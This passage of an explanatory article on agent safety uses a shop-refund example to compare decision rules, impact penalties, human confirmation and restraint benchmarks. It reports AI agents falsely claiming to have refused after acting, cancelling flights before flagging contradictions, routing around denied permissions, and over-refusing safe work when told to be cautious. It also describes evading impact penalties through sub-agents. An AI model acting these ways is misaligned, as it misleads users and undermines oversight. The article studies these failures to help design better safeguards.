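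The 2% figure could just as easily be wrong. If 5% of proposed refunds are harmful, the expected loss in the 500-dollar case rises to 5.5 dollars. Searching can itself raise this rate, because it tends to select candidates that its scorer overrates.

A forecast that catches 80% of harmful refunds overall may still miss every case where a gift looks like a duplicate order. If one in ten double-charge complaints involves such a gift, the chance that refunding a complaint does harm is still about 10% after a "safe" forecast, not 0.43%. The expected loss is then 50 dollars, ten times the cost of the check.

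### More cautious rules

One rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, asking costs at most 5 dollars and refunding may cost 500, so the agent always asks, however unlikely the harm. But if the reviewer can make a mistake, asking could lose 505 dollars, 5 more than refunding without asking, so the agent would absurdly skip the check.

Using the worst plausible rates works better than using the worst outcome. With a detection rate of 44%, the expected loss is 5.9 dollars, so the agent asks a person. This method makes the agent more careful when the operator has little data, and less so as evidence accumulates. The operator still has to decide which rates are plausible.

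Another option is a cap on the probability of harm. The table compares a 1% cap with the expected-loss rule after a "safe" forecast.

| Possible loss | Harmful refunds the forecast catches | Chance of harm | Expected-loss rule | 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 0.43% | Act | Act |
| 500 | 50% | 1.06% | Ask | Ask |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.43% | Ask | Act |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1.06% | Ask | Ask |

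The cap leads to the wrong choice in the third row because it doesn't account for the size of the loss. An operator could set a lower cap for larger payments, but would still need to know the chance of harm. A cap on each action also doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of actions.

Under refusal by default, a tool call runs only if it meets stated conditions, so no probabilities are needed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a program that checks for three kinds of gap before each call. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, it makes one limited attempt to verify it and hands over to a person if that fails. If the action creates a binding commitment, the agent needs explicit approval for that action.

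The tests covered seven models in 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones. Instructing GPT-4o to be cautious was enough alone to reduce the number of safe scenarios it completed from 19 to one. With the checking program, GPT-4o completed 22, and the program blocked 90% of the hazardous actions. Across all seven models, the program blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and allowed 75% to 92% of safe ones. Because there were only 24 safe scenarios, a different result in one would change the percentage of safe actions allowed by about four points, but the drop from 19 to one is too large to be chance.

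The call contains every required detail and the customer has asked for her money back, so this program would probably allow the mistaken refund unless the operator had made comparing the delivery addresses one of the conditions.

### The value of waiting

All these rules assume the agent must decide now. If information will arrive later and the agent can't undo the action, waiting has value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea in environmental economics, as did Claude Henry in the same year. A developer who builds on wild land can't restore it after learning that it was valuable, but could have waited and still built the next year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

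In the simplest version, waiting reveals the truth. Let $p$ be the chance that a refund is a mistake, $L$ the loss if it is, and $B$ the benefit of a correct refund. Refunding now is worth $(1-p)B-pL$ on average, and never refunding is worth zero. Before the cost of delay, waiting is worth $(1-p)B$, because the agent then refunds only when it is right. Compared with the better of the two immediate choices, the information is worth

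$$\min\bigl(pL,\;(1-p)B\bigr).$$

For order 1183, let $p$ be 10%, $L$ 100 dollars and $B$ 20 dollars. The information is then worth 10 dollars, and `get_order` provides it in a second for almost nothing. Even if the chance of a gift were only 0.43%, the information would be worth 43 cents, far more than the call costs.

Waiting has this value only if the agent will learn something that could change its choice, so waiting to critique the same complaint again has no such value.

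### When waiting also closes options

Delay can be irreversible too. Suppose `get_order` is unavailable, the customer will take a day to reply, and the packing run starts tonight. If the agent waits and the order is a duplicate, the shop will ship the parcel and spend 15 dollars to get it back. With a 90% chance of a duplicate, waiting costs 13.5 dollars on average, more than the 10 dollars that the customer's answer is worth. On these figures, the agent should cancel and refund the order now, even though it may be a gift.

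The agent can avoid this choice by using `hold_order`. It places a hold, asks the customer and releases the hold if she wants the gift sent, though the delivery may then be late. Before deciding how long to look for evidence, the agent should therefore check which options will expire, so that it can use its first actions to preserve them.

### Penalising lost options

A designer can build this preference into the agent's objective, so that the agent keeps options open even when nobody has estimated the chance of harm. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It measures how much harder it has become to reach other states than it would have been in a baseline state $s'$:

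$$d(s,s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\bigl(R(s',x)-R(s,x),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s,x)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$.

Suppose order 1183 has four possible states: active and paid, held and paid, cancelled and paid, or cancelled and refunded. Before packing begins, the agent can reach all four if it does nothing. It can still reach all four after a hold, so the penalty is zero if we ignore the extra step. After the cancellation and refund, it can reach only the last state, so the penalty is 3/4. The hold has the lower penalty even though the agent doesn't know about the gift.

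If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized when other people use up options. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, this led an agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person couldn't eat it. A shop agent with this baseline might obstruct the packing team, because packing an order also removes options. The problem is smaller if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but that requires predicting what everyone else would have done.

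Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't compare individual states. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue them. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for action $a$ is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could attain on goal $i$ after taking $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, gaining power costs as much as losing it.

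The penalty measures only what this agent could attain. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the damage while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged. This matters for software agents that can start other agents or scheduled jobs.

Both penalties also apply to justified actions. If order 1183 is a duplicate, the shop should cancel and refund it, even though this closes the same options as a mistaken refund would. A penalty strong enough to prevent the mistaken refund would also block the correct one. The penalties are most useful for choosing the order of actions, and the agent should decide separately whether to take the irreversible one.

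### Asking a person

In practice, developers usually leave that decision to a person. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate software through the screen, describes three levels of confirmation:

- The user must take over for the final step of changing a password, or to bypass a browser's security warning.
- The agent must always ask immediately before deleting data, sending a message, confirming a financial transaction or changing who has access to an account.
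- Approval in the original request can be enough for uploading, moving or renaming files, or logging in to a site the user asked to visit.

The guide advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can, then pause to ask a person just before the risky action. The request should explain the action and its risk. It may cover several imminent, well-defined actions, but not future steps that are still unclear. The agent should never treat text on a web page as permission.

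Other developers' documentation is similar but less detailed. Google's Gemini models can return a safety decision that allows each proposed action, requires confirmation or blocks it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* advises asking a person to confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences. Anthropic's models can return several actions at once, so it tells developers to run any human check before each action in the batch. Otherwise the program could carry out every step of a purchase after a single approval.

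Under these rules, the agent in the shop would ask for confirmation before making the refund and sending the email, but the outcome depends on whom it asks and what the request contains. If it asks the customer "Refund order 1183?", she will probably agree, because she believes the shop charged her twice. If the request includes the delivery address, she may recognise the order as her gift.

### How carefully people review requests

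Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

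Anthropic used this study to argue for its own automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The comparison also doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would block. But the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and independent sources describe the same problem. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of agents' file problems partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request gave too little information.

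These figures change the expected-loss rule. If the reviewer notices a fraction $d$ of harmful actions, a check is worthwhile only if

$$d\,p\,L > C.$$

In the 10,000-dollar case, a review costs 5 dollars, and a perfect reviewer saves 43 dollars. A reviewer who notices 13.6% of harmful refunds saves only 5.8 dollars, and one who notices 5% saves 2.1 dollars, less than the review costs. Reviewers of refunds may do better than testers reading shell commands, but an operator who assumes perfect review will overestimate the protection.

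Asking a person less often could help. If the agent asks about all 1,000 refunds in the example, 20 of its requests concern harmful refunds. If it asks only after a warning, it makes 65 requests, and 16 of them concern harmful refunds. Each request then deserves more attention, but no person reviews the four harmful refunds that the forecast misses.

Better approval requests could also help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. An example from the work on file problems is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference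 suggests that they engage more with a description of what the agent intends to do.

When a person rejects an action because of its effect, the agent also has to rule out other actions with the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for another way to do a task after a user denies permission. This is useful when the agent can do the task without a sensitive file, but not when the user objects to the task itself. If an employee rejects a refund for order 1183, the agent shouldn't offer the same amount as a gift card.

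### InferAct's selective warnings

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduced InferAct, an early system that tried to involve a person only when an action looked wrong. InferAct checks only actions on a prepared list, such as clicking "Buy Now". When the agent attempts one, a language model infers the agent's task from its actions and observations, then checks whether completing that task would fulfil the user's request. If not, InferAct warns the user before the action runs. In one case, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and the agent had selected custom-sized ones.

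In the simulated store WebShop, the agent's success rate rose from 30.0% to 47.7% after three rounds of warnings and written corrections. Reviewing every task raised it to 57.0%, but InferAct had at most half of the tasks reviewed. The "user" in these experiments was GPT-4 Turbo with access to the correct answers, so the results don't reflect human inattention. Fang and colleagues also ran a small test of InferAct with real users.

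The InferAct paper measures cost by adding up missed mistakes and false alarms, which it acknowledges is too simple. This treats an unwanted purchase and an unnecessary question as equally bad. InferAct would miss the mistake in the duplicate-order case, because the customer did ask for a refund.

### Whether agents know when not to act

If people approve almost everything, the agent's own restraint matters more. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this restraint with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version differs in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

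The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should not have. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, where the models passed an average of 28% of pairs.

The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In some runs, agents noticed the problem only after acting. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted or delivered the result and then claimed to have refused, so a user who read only the final message would believe that nothing had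 happened.

Language models generated these tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models don't always do better. Successive Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

Looking further doesn't help if the agent ignores what it finds. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's response. So an agent might open order 1183, see the second address and refund the gift anyway, unless the program that executes its calls enforces the address check.
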